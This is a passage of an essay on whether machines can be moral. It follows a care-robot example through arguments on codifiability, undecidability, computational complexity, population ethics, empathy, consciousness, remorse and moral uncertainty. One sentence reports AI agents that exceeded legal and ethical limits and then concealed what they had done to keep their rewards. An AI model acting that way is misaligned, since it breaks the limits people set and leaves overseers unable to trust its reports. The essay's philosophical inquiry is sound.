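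McDowell takes a deeper argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone is told to keep adding 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. According to McDowell, the rest of us agree on how to continue because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and this applies to kindness as well as arithmetic.

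A pocket calculator doesn't share our way of life, but it still writes 1002 after 1000 when it repeatedly adds 2. If arithmetic and kindness depend on a shared way of life in the same way, we can't conclude from this difference that machines could go on as we do in arithmetic but not in ethics.

It does give engineers a reason for caution, because they can check a calculator against a formula but can check a moral judgement only against people's judgements, and only in the cases they think to test. Delphi's answer that genocide was acceptable if it made everybody happy was a moral error comparable to 1004. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that some of Delphi's critics went further and argued that machines cannot learn morality because it is too complex and open-ended. But language models have learned to converse, and conversation is also complex and open-ended.

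### Software that no robot can always judge

A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a moral choice that depends on such a problem.

An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has reformed, delivers software for a railway switch. The software may be harmless, or it may contain malicious code that sends a trolley at workers on a closed track when a certain signal arrives. A robot guard can read all of the software. The robot should release the engineer and let her install the software if it is harmless, and keep her in custody if it is not. So there is one right choice, and the robot has all the information that determines it.

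The proof begins with the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop, and others run for ever. If a perfect checker could always determine which, given any program and its input, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Given the text of some program, Contrary uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in this case, so there can be no perfect checker.

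Englert and colleagues then show that a perfect robot guard would be a perfect checker in disguise:

1. Take any program B, with its input, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write switch software that contains a copy of B. When a signal arrives, the software counts its length and runs B for that number of steps.
3. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley at the workers. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone.
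4. If B stops after 5,000 steps, a signal of 5,000 characters will therefore kill the workers. If B never stops, no signal will.
5. A guard that always recognised malicious software could therefore always tell whether B stops, which no algorithm can do.

The switch software never gets stuck, since it runs B for only a limited number of steps each time. The guard, however, has to consider signals of every possible length. It can try longer and longer signals and will eventually find a trick if there is one, but if there is none, it will search forever.

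For each robot, there is some software that it misjudges or never finishes judging, but another robot might judge that software correctly.

It is also not clear that people do any better. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about human guards. But if B searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, a human guard would have to settle the conjecture to know whether to let the engineer go.

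The guard can avoid disaster if it doesn't have to be right every time. It could accept only software that comes with a computer-checkable proof of safety, as Englert and colleagues recommend for real intelligent machines. It would then reject some harmless software. In the thought experiment this means locking up an innocent engineer, but a real railway could send her home and keep the old switch. Englert and colleagues also concede that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial, and they worry that governments could cite the theorem to excuse their machines' war crimes as provably unavoidable.

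Two later works apply similar reasoning to machines themselves. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formally defines a moral machine, without claiming that the definition is the right one. Even if no algorithm could sort all possible machines into moral and immoral ones, a particular machine could still be moral, just as some programs clearly stop even though no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will.

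*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that a machine which learns its ethics cannot be a full moral agent, because no algorithm can establish with certainty that the machine will reach a decision in every scenario. But the halting problem rules out only a general test of whether any program will stop, and engineers can often prove that a particular program does. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, and its designer can limit the number of words. The paper would say that a machine fails to act morally if it runs out of time and carries on as before, but by that standard people who freeze in an emergency are not full moral agents either.

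Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so one could in principle work out whether it will ever stop, though that could take longer than the age of the universe.

### Moral calculations that take too long

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applies it to the problems a machine would have to solve to follow various moral theories. The first assumption, a very generous one, is that the machine can instantly look up how good the result of any course of action would be. Ada's robot would then only have to find the best one.

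If the robot may take only one action, it looks up one value for each. But it could ask Ada why she refused, offer the tablet again after lunch, phone the doctor, or do several of these. The value of a combination need not equal the sum of its parts' values. Order can matter too, since Ada may forgive a call to the doctor if the robot talked to her first. The table shows how many options the robot must compare if it can take each action at most once.

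| Actions available | One action only | Any combination | Any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

Checking the last number of plans would take about 210 years at a billion plans a second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra action, so it eventually outgrows any such power.

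Without the magical lookup, the robot also has to predict results. One standard method represents causes and effects as a network of probabilities. Calculating these probabilities, even approximately, is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. Finding the best policy for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future is undecidable.

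Following rules often takes less computation than weighing consequences. Stenseke cites a result by Felix Lindner and colleagues that a computer can check a plan against certain duty-based principles in time proportional to the plan's length, whereas checking it against utilitarianism is intractable. But a robot can apply a rule about refusals quickly only once it has recognised a refusal, and somebody must already have found out that the rule works well.

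No learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all logically possible worlds, so a method succeeds only if its built-in assumptions suit the world it is in. Designers of a machine that learns ethics must likewise decide which cases it should treat as similar, and these decisions need a moral defence.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion depends on the assumptions that P ≠ NP, that the machine must find the best answer even in the worst case, and that the problem has no structure that would make it easier to solve. If the value of a combination of actions were the sum of the values of its actions, for example, the robot could include every action with a positive value and ignore the rest.

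People face the same limits and do not compare a million plans before phoning a doctor. Stenseke suggests that such limits also constrain human moral thinking, and that a theory requiring impossible calculations needs revising if it is to guide action. A utilitarian can accept this and keep the theory as the standard for what is right, while using simpler rules to make decisions.

Approximation helps with some problems, but not all. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and any unwatched child may get into mischief. The general problem behind this example, the restless bandit, is intractable even to approximate. Kindergartens can still operate because their staff don't face the worst case mathematicians can construct, and nobody expects their supervision to be optimal.

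Designers can also keep a robot's decision problems small. Winfield's consequence engine compared about 30 single actions at a time, whereas comparing every combination of them would have taken more than a billion simulations. Stenseke accepts that the results may have limited relevance to many real systems, and that they have little to do with the usual ethical worries about care robots, such as deception and dignity.

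### Good principles that cannot all be true

The third kind of result comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) brought a group of theorems from this field into machine ethics. They appear to show that no formal ranking of such outcomes can respect all of our strong moral intuitions, a problem that faster computers would not solve.

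An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how the conflict arises. The numbers measure how well people's lives go, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| Outcome | Who exists, and how well they live | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 |
| B | The same 10 people at 101, and 990 others at 1 | 2,000 |
| C | The same 1,000 people as in B, all at 3 | 3,000 |

B seems better than A because the original ten people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. C seems better than B because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher, and they share it equally. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C should be better than A. But most people think a thousand lives barely worth living are not better than ten excellent ones. Each of these judgements is plausible, but they cannot all be true.

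A robot that ranks outcomes by a single number must violate at least one of these intuitions, though its designer can choose which. If the robot adds up welfare, it will prefer C to A. If it averages welfare, it will prefer A to B, even though B is better for everyone in A.

Eckersley argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support systems and autonomous weapons, should therefore not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense, which give every outcome a definite score. He shows that the impossibility theorems can become uncertainty theorems, which set a minimum for how uncertain a machine must be. In the example, any consistent ranking makes at most two of the three comparisons true. A machine's degrees of confidence in the three can therefore add up to no more than 200%, which means they cannot all exceed about 67%.

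This is an attractive way to avoid false precision, but an uncertain machine still has to act. To choose between A and C, it needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that rule will also need a defence.

The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They came from philosophers who examined their own intuitions, and a government committee that tried to rank every possible population would face the same contradiction. Most people avoid it because they never have to produce a complete ranking. Ada's robot doesn't need one either, because its choices won't affect how many people will ever exist. The contradiction is more serious for a system that plans health or climate policy over generations.

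It is also less clear that the theorems are a problem for every machine trained with a numerical objective. Eckersley treats the loss functions used in training as equivalent to utility functions, but a language model's pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text and does not rank populations.

### Perfect procedures and adequate ones

A perfect moral procedure would give the right answer in every possible case, while an adequate one would make mistakes that are rare and mild enough for the job in the cases likely to arise. Chess programs illustrate the difference. No computer can search every possible game, but programs have been able to beat the best human players since the 1990s.

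Even if no perfect moral procedure exists, an adequate one might. To rule that out, a critic must also show how often and how badly any procedure would fail, and neither the three formal results nor McDowell's argument does so. McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about conduct hold for the most part. That might be good enough for a robot that reminds people to take vitamins, but hardly for one that controls missiles.

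Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, but they distinguish these from mistakes of moral judgement. Suppose a tired carer handles 20 of every 1,000 refusals badly, mostly because she misreads a label or forgets to call back. A robot handles 5 badly, all through poor moral judgement. If morality cannot be codified, the robot may never eliminate these mistakes, but the residents could still be better off with it, unless its 5 mistakes are much worse than her 20.

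Worst cases matter more when somebody is looking for them. The engineer in the railway example could write her software to fool the guard, and members of the public found Delphi's worst answers by trying to make it fail. A relative who wants control of Ada's money might learn which remarks make her robot classify her as confused, although Ada is not trying to trick it. Even if the robot rarely made mistakes in ordinary use, her doctor would know little about how it would cope with that relative.

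Stenseke concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible, but later wrote a doctoral thesis about building imperfect ones. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that developers should work from the bottom up and pay close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate. For Ada's robot, that would mean finding out what good carers do when someone refuses tablets, how often they get it wrong, and which of their mistakes do lasting harm.

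## What do people bring to a moral decision that a robot may lack?

Suppose a nurse, rather than a robot, is in the kitchen when Ada refuses her tablet. The nurse might notice that Ada is frightened and feel sorry for her. If the clinic told her to report every refusal, she could decline. If she did break Ada's confidence, she could apologise and mean it. Critics of machine ethics argue that robots lack one or another of these capacities and so cannot be moral, however good their procedures are.

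Some of these capacities help an agent choose well, while others make it fair to praise or blame the agent for its choice. A six-year-old may be right to tell her grandmother to take a tablet, but nobody would blame the child for forgetting to. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that critics often don't make clear whether they are denying only that machines can be full moral agents, or making the stronger claim that machines cannot even be "functionally moral", meaning able to do the right thing reliably. Ada needs the robot to do the right thing every morning, and whether it can deserve blame matters to her mainly when something has gone wrong.

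### Noticing what matters

Practical wisdom is the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and respond well without a complete rule. Aristotle observed that young people can become good at geometry but lack the experience needed for practical wisdom. The bioethicist Churchill (2026) makes a similar point in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*: "Unlike music and mathematics, ethics has no prodigies." Churchill thinks that recognising an ethical problem takes emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning. A machine with greatly improved logic might therefore still fail to recognise one.

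A nurse who has visited Ada for a year might remember that the daughter has started to mention care homes. Ada's request for secrecy would then be less about the tablet than about staying in her own house. A nurse on her first visit would miss this, however well she reasoned, because nothing in the request reveals it.

This is a testable argument about choosing well. MedEthEx could not have taken the care home into account, because it used only the duties that an ethicist had scored. A language model could do so if it had been given the earlier conversations. But so far models seem to detect less than people do, judging by the test with videos filmed from the actor's point of view.

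Models also gain experience differently from people. A nurse might tell a family about a patient's refusal, find that the patient never confides in her again, and learn from her mistake. A language model is trained on accounts of many such cases but seldom receives information about what happened after its own advice. This is due to how companies train and use the models, and it could change. A care robot could record its decisions and learn from the results, but its early mistakes would affect people like Ada.

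### Feeling for other people

The lawyer Bonnie Docherty argues that robots should not decide to kill in battle because they lack compassion and cannot truly understand the value of a human life. She says people feel the emotional weight of harming someone, and that this restrains them. In Ada's kitchen, compassion might lead the nurse to notice Ada's distress before reasoning about it, and the thought of humiliating Ada would make the nurse hesitate to pick up the phone.

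Empathy can be cognitive, which means working out what someone else feels, or affective, which means feeling it too. A robot that could tell from a person's voice that they were ashamed would have some cognitive empathy. If it has no feelings, it cannot have affective empathy.

The usual evidence that affective empathy matters comes from psychopaths, who are often good at reading other people's feelings but unmoved by them. However, their lack of empathy may not be what makes them behave badly. Sharkey describes a reply by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that empathy is biased and not very motivating, and that psychopaths also feel little guilt and care little about punishment. Prinz still thinks that moral judgement requires emotions such as anger and disapproval, which an unfeeling robot would lack.

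The comparison with psychopaths has another weakness. A psychopath has desires of his own and little concern for others to restrain them. The psychologist Bertram Malle suggests that robots will need less empathy than people because they have no selfish tendencies for it to balance. Malle has a point, but a robot that wants nothing for itself could still neglect Ada if its objective covered only tablets. Machines trained with rewards may also have selfish tendencies. Churchill mentions AI agents that went beyond legal and ethical limits and then hid what they had done, evidently because they would have lost their rewards if found out.

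The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh agrees that robots which merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. He proposes building robots that appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He thinks this is less troubling than it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. Ada, for example, infers the nurse's compassion from the nurse's face, voice and actions.

Coeckelbergh is right about how people come to trust one another, but a nurse's sympathetic face is also evidence of how she will act in situations nobody has planned for. Designers can give a robot a sympathetic face that has no connection with the part of the program that decides whether to phone the daughter. Ada would then trust the robot for a reason unrelated to its decisions. Choosing well depends on whether something in the robot affects its decisions the way concern affects a good nurse's, such as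 by making Ada's distress count even when no rule mentions it. No one has shown that only a feeling could do this.

### A body that can be hurt

Sharkey doubts that machines will develop a sense of morality because they are not alive. She relies on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the biology of mammals. Mammals avoid pain and look after themselves. The chemistry of attachment extends this care to their young and their kin, so they feel "anxious and awful" when their young or kin are in danger. They also enjoy company and approval and suffer when others shun them, so they come to adopt social standards as their own. Sharkey argues that a robot without a living body does not care about itself, so it has no concern that could extend to anyone else. The nurse has been ill and has needed help in the bathroom, and she knows how it feels when other people discuss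 her health behind her back.

Churchland's account may well explain how people became moral, but it does not show that this is the only way to become moral, just as many people learned to count on their fingers though counting doesn't require fingers. Sharkey concedes that whether robots could one day feel pain seems to be a matter of belief, since there is little evidence that they could.

Researchers in developmental robotics, who try to have robots learn as infants do, also think that ethics needs a body, but not necessarily a living one. Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, argues that a robot should learn ethics from the connections between its movements and what it senses, rather than from abstract rules programmed by engineers. It would first learn to predict the effects of its own actions. It would then work out what people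 intend by interpreting their actions as if they were its own, as some psychologists think infants do. Whenever a prediction failed, it would adjust. It would gradually pick up ethical rules this way, through imitation and trial and error among people.

This is a plausible way for a robot to learn how firmly it may hold Ada's arm. It is harder to see how the robot would learn to keep a secret, because breaking a confidence produces no particular signal in its joints. Pitti describes the designs as still speculative and accepts that such a robot must be free to act and sometimes fail. Language models, meanwhile, have learned a good deal about secrets from text alone. They may understand secrets less well than someone who has had one betrayed, but their progress is evidence against the view that a machine can learn ethics only through sensorimotor experience.

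### Being conscious

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that the decisive capacity is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way but has no experiences. Véliz thinks of algorithms as something like functional zombies, because they do some of the things people do without feeling anything. Her central argument can be put in four steps:

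1. Beings that do not feel cannot value anything.
2. Beings that do not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms do not feel.
4. Therefore, algorithms cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

In Ada's case, the nurse may wince as she imagines the daughter's phone call, because she remembers being humiliated herself. For the robot, Ada's humiliation would be an item on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight. Véliz requires only that the nurse have some experience of pleasure and pain, not that she have felt exactly what Ada would feel. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

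Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same thing, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience. The zombie comparison does not support that conclusion. By definition, a zombie nurse would say and do whatever the real nurse does, so she would treat Ada equally well. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not necessary for choosing well. Véliz argues separately that real machines will choose worse because instructions capture only rough substitutes for what matters. For example, a program that avoids making people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, would refuse to vaccinate children. But this is the earlier argument about codifiability, and it would apply equally to a conscious machine that followed the same instructions.

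Semler (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and goes through what the robot would need to be a moral agent.

A robot would need to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Even in people, many of these involve no particular experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of that belief, without experiencing the belief at all.

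A robot would also need moral concepts. It could know that people want to avoid pain, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know how pain feels, but Semler thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations.

Next, it would have to respond to moral reasons, which means noticing that Ada would be humiliated, treating this as a reason against the phone call, and deciding differently if the facts were different. Finally, it would need moral understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which understanding why something is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion about a new but similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

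Semler also questions whether a little experience could do as much as Véliz thinks. Ordinary sadness does not teach anyone what depression is like. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet people can understand why it is wrong to hurt one. The octopus is a weaker example than it seems, because the people who understand this have all been in pain themselves. Semler admits this, and also admits that the case for a moral agent without consciousness is partly speculative, since no such agent exists. But the burden of proof does seem to lie with anyone who thinks the robot would decide wrongly if it knew everything about Ada's humiliation except how it feels.

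The argument about praise and blame is more evenly balanced. On some theories, holding someone responsible means resenting the ill will in what she did or being grateful for the goodwill. On these theories, resenting a robot that feels nothing might be as misplaced as resenting the weather. Semler accepts that people whose theories emphasise emotion will not be convinced.

Moor does not deny that full ethical agents need consciousness, but he refuses to assume that future machines will lack it, since nobody can be certain. Véliz replies that she cannot prove that rocks are not sentient either, and that anyone who thinks an algorithm is sentient should supply the evidence. Her reply is reasonable for today's machines, but it also shows that her third step is a claim about existing machines. If engineers built a machine that felt pain, the first two steps would no longer count against it.

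### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons always chose as well as people do. They imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the same rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. It seems wrong to send either man to fight if others are available, although both act as a good soldier would. They argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it cannot treat anything as a reason. They consider this objection serious, but accept that much better behaviour by the weapons could outweigh it.

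One nurse might keep Ada's secret because Ada is lucid and asked her to, another because she dislikes the daughter, and a third to avoid paperwork. All three would say nothing this morning. But the nurse who dislikes the daughter would also keep quiet if Ada were badly confused, and the one avoiding paperwork would keep quiet even if the medicine were insulin instead of this tablet. Motives matter largely because they predict what someone will do in other cases. We can test what a robot does in other cases by changing the details, without settling whether it has motives.

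Even if the robot passes every such check, Purves and colleagues would say that it did not keep the secret for Ada's sake. That may well affect whether the robot deserves praise, but it is much less clearly a reason for Ada to prefer the nurse.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) counters that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, so it may be morally better to use a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Likewise, a care robot would have no grudge against Ada's daughter. However, a machine without bad motives can still serve other people's bad motives. If a drug company designed the robot to sell more tablets, Ada could reasonably complain about the reasons behind its reminders, even though they were the company's.

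Semler argues that a machine could act for moral reasons. If a robot believes that keeping a secret is right, wants to do what is right, and keeps the secret as a result, it has acted for a moral reason. Purves and colleagues would answer that a machine cannot have even the belief-like attitudes this requires. That answer was easier to accept in 2015 than it is now, because steering experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that something inside a language model plays at least part of the role that a reason plays in a person. Philosophers can still dispute whether it amounts to a belief.

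### Being able to refuse

Matthias complains that Arkin's governor, unlike a soldier, cannot question its commands, and Véliz extends this complaint to civilian software. In the United States, for-profit colleges have used algorithms to find customers for expensive and nearly worthless degrees. The algorithms looked for people in the poorest areas who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A person in that job might come to think it wrong and resign, but the algorithm could not, just as a killer robot cannot become a pacifist.

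Ada would be safer with a robot that could refuse an order from the clinic to hide the tablet in her tea. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a similar case, from research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a chief physician orders a nurse to give medicine to an unwilling patient. The nurse refuses out of respect for the patient's autonomy, knowing that the patient can do without the medicine.

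Machines can already refuse in this sense. Arkin's governor blocks attacks that the robot's own planning software proposes, and some language models playing a household android disobeyed orders in order to protect a child. Véliz could reply that the models were following their training, and that real freedom would mean being able to reject the goals that training gave them. But the nurse did not choose her upbringing either. She can revise what her parents taught her, and a robot that could revise its values in response to criticism would be more like her. Some philosophers still see a difference, because they liken a designer's control to covert manipulation, which excuses the person manipulated from blame.

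This deeper freedom seems relevant to whether a robot deserves blame, but it might be better if Ada lacked it. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say they are glad their machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, thinks a robot should never be free to set aside moral thinking for selfish reasons, as people sometimes do.

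A robot also needs a way to decide when to refuse a request. Suppose Ada asks for a fourth glass of wine. If her doctor had given instructions about heavy drinking, the Andersons would have the robot refuse and contact the doctor. Erica Neely, who also contributed to the paper, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. One that Ada bought as an extra pair of hands should fetch the glass. Even a care robot might do so if she were dying and the wine would cheer her up. To refuse only when it should, a robot would therefore have to recognise what matters in each case.

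### Answering for what one has done

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam asks the doctors not to intervene further, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do all they can, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. The father, a philosopher, spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in practice he often favoured his own family. Adam consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

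Sparrow thinks most people will find Adam's behaviour shallow, though nobody would say the same of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments or followed a good mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone competent could do the calculation or diagnose the car, so it doesn't matter who does, but a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Adam cannot pass the decision to anyone else, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for what he himself did.

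The weight of moral advice also depends partly on who gives it. Someone who has sat beside a dying parent may give Adam advice that would be empty, even in the same words, from a person who had never thought seriously about death. A machine has no such experience. Sparrow adds that it lacks a face and body expressive enough for people to tell real remorse from a show of it.

Bernard Williams helps explain why remorse and regret might matter even when someone has chosen well. He described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Because he was the one who did it, the driver will feel something that no bystander feels, which Williams called *agent-regret*, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams also argued that when two obligations conflict, the one that gives way still leaves something behind, either regret or something owed. This is called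 the *moral residue*. If the nurse rightly decides that the daughter must know, she still owes Ada an honest explanation and probably an apology, and she would misunderstand what she had done if she thought that choosing correctly had closed the matter.

A robot could do much of what the residue requires. It could tell Ada what it had done and why, warn her that it might have to do so again, and ask how she would like it to speak to her daughter. It could also learn from the episode. Keith Miller and colleagues, discussed by Sharkey, would not call a machine's decision ethical unless the machine could reconsider it afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. Winfield's robots could not do this. Malle thinks a morally competent robot needs no free will as long as it can take blame into account when it acts in future. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the ability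 to respond to blame as an engineering requirement for military robots, because such robots are certain to make some mistakes.

This may still leave out what Ada wants most. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, note that a person who apologises expresses remorse and takes responsibility, as well as repairing trust. A chatbot produces the words because people say such things, and there are reasons to doubt that it is the kind of agent that can apologise. Punishment raises the same difficulty. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would be just for show, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it.

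These arguments are strong, but they mostly concern responsibility. Sparrow's story supports this reading, because he stipulates that the app's advice matches that of a panel of experts, so the fault lies in how Adam used it. Expecting to feel guilty helps people behave well, but a robot might get a similar effect from a rule that penalizes breaking a confidence. Sparrow would answer that only the designers and users face a moral dilemma, because the machine cannot feel remorse. Even if he is right, Ada's robot must still do something when she asks it to keep quiet, and some responses would be better for her than others.

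### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that an agent can be moral without free will, mental states or responsibility. They start from the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer chooses to describe. At a suitable level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A care robot that talks to Ada, gives her reminders without being prompted and adapts them to her habits would qualify.

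Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as responsible, so "mindless morality" makes no sense. She also worries that if people start to blame algorithms, the people who designed and sold them will escape blame. This is a serious reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it does not show that they aren't. The rest of the dispute is partly about words, since Floridi and Sanders agree that responsibility requires the right intentional states, and Véliz agrees that algorithms without feelings can do people a great deal of good and harm.

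Torrance (2009), in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, draws a more practical distinction between moral *producers*, who have duties towards others, and moral *consumers*, to whom others have duties. Chickens may be only consumers, and a robot that feels nothing might be only a producer. Torrance thinks that even if robots cannot have genuine duties, they will need a "paraethics", a set of expectations about how they should behave that resembles ordinary ethics. Ada's family would then not have to decide whether the robot has a mind before insisting that it keep her confidences.

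### What people get wrong

So far the nurse has been at her best, but she might be at the end of a double shift and dreading an argument with the daughter. She might keep Ada's secret because that is easiest, yet sincerely believe she is doing it to respect Ada's autonomy.

The Andersons argue that people are "far from ideal ethical reasoners" because evolution has made them favour themselves and their own group. Engineers can design machines without this bias, and the Andersons hope such machines might even serve as role models. Arkin makes a similar case for robots in war. Besides being free of fear and anger, robots might have better sensors than soldiers and combine information faster. They might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress see what they expect to see, and could report misconduct by soldiers around them.

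According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Arkin relied mainly on a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, for example by unnecessarily hitting someone or damaging property.

Such findings are a good answer to anyone who compares real robots with ideal people, but they are weaker as an argument for robots, because evidence that soldiers behave badly does not show that a machine would behave better. A robot with no fear for itself can still pick up human prejudices from its training. In Ng and Kasneci's experiment, GPT-4o nearly always gave a celebrity priority over an ordinary traveller, though it had nothing to gain from either.

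Arkin and Docherty are also both describing effects of human emotion. The emotions that make a frightened soldier shoot too soon come with others that make him hesitate to shoot a child. A machine without emotions lacks both kinds, and whether that is an improvement depends on the job and on what the designers have put in their place. The tired nurse may well make a worse decision about the tablet than a good robot would, but Ada can blame her for it and later forgive her.

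## How do machines and people handle cases with no clear answer?

Ada's case may have no clear answer, even for a rested nurse or a well-designed robot. Suppose her doctor has found her lucid, the tablet is important, and the robot's designer still cannot decide how to weigh her wish for privacy against her health. The designer can write that doubt into the program as numbers. A language model contains no such numbers to inspect, so researchers have given models contested cases and studied their answers, sometimes alongside people's answers to the same cases.

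### Putting moral doubt into numbers

The designer is unsure which of two views is right. On the welfare view, the robot should do whatever leaves Ada best off. On the autonomy view, a lucid adult should decide who hears about her health. The designer gives the welfare view a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 and the autonomy view 0.4.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend a rule for such cases. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to some moral theory. To find its expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies each theory's score for the act by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

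expected choiceworthiness = (credence in theory 1 × theory 1's score) + (credence in theory 2 × theory 2's score) + …

The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. With some invented scores for Ada's case, the sums look like this:

| Robot's action | Welfare view (0.6) | Autonomy view (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 8 | −10 | 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8 |
| Talk to Ada first | 6 | 4 | 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2 |
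| Keep quiet | 0 | 5 | 0 + 2.0 = 2.0 |

Talking to Ada first, about why she refused and who might be told, gets the best overall score by a wide margin, although neither view ranks it first. The designer doesn't need to be sure about the 0.6, because with these scores talking first stays best for any credence in the welfare view from 15% to 87%.

MacAskill and Ord give a similar example. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would leave Anne with a welfare of 50 or Charlotte with 100, and half each would leave both with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial scores 49 if Charlotte doesn't count and 98 if she does, an average of 73.5, while giving it all to either patient averages 50. Susan can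 be certain that splitting is slightly wrong, because on each view another option is slightly better. Splitting still seems sensible, since the alternatives risk doing something much worse.

MacAskill and Ord argue that people can reasonably assign probabilities to moral claims, even though moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, are not matters of chance. If the autonomy view is true, it was never going to be false. The same goes for mathematics, where the 1,000th digit of π is fixed, yet someone who hasn't worked it out could reasonably pay up to $1 for a bet that wins $10 if it is a 7. MacAskill and Ord add that people often can't tell whether their doubt is factual or moral. A doctor who wonders whether Ada is competent to refuse may not know whether she is missing a fact about Ada's mind or is unsure what competence requires, and it would be odd if the right thing to do depended on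 which it was.

A designer who dislikes the arithmetic could have the robot follow whichever view is most likely. That robot would call the daughter, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. But suppose the designer notices that the welfare view is two slightly different views, each with a credence of 0.3, and that both favor calling her. The autonomy view is now the most likely single view, so the robot does not call, even though nothing relevant to the case has changed.

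Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, because both versions of the welfare view favour telling. But it has a stranger fault, which MacAskill and Ord show with the example of Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A, slightly spoiled | 3 | 1 | 2 |

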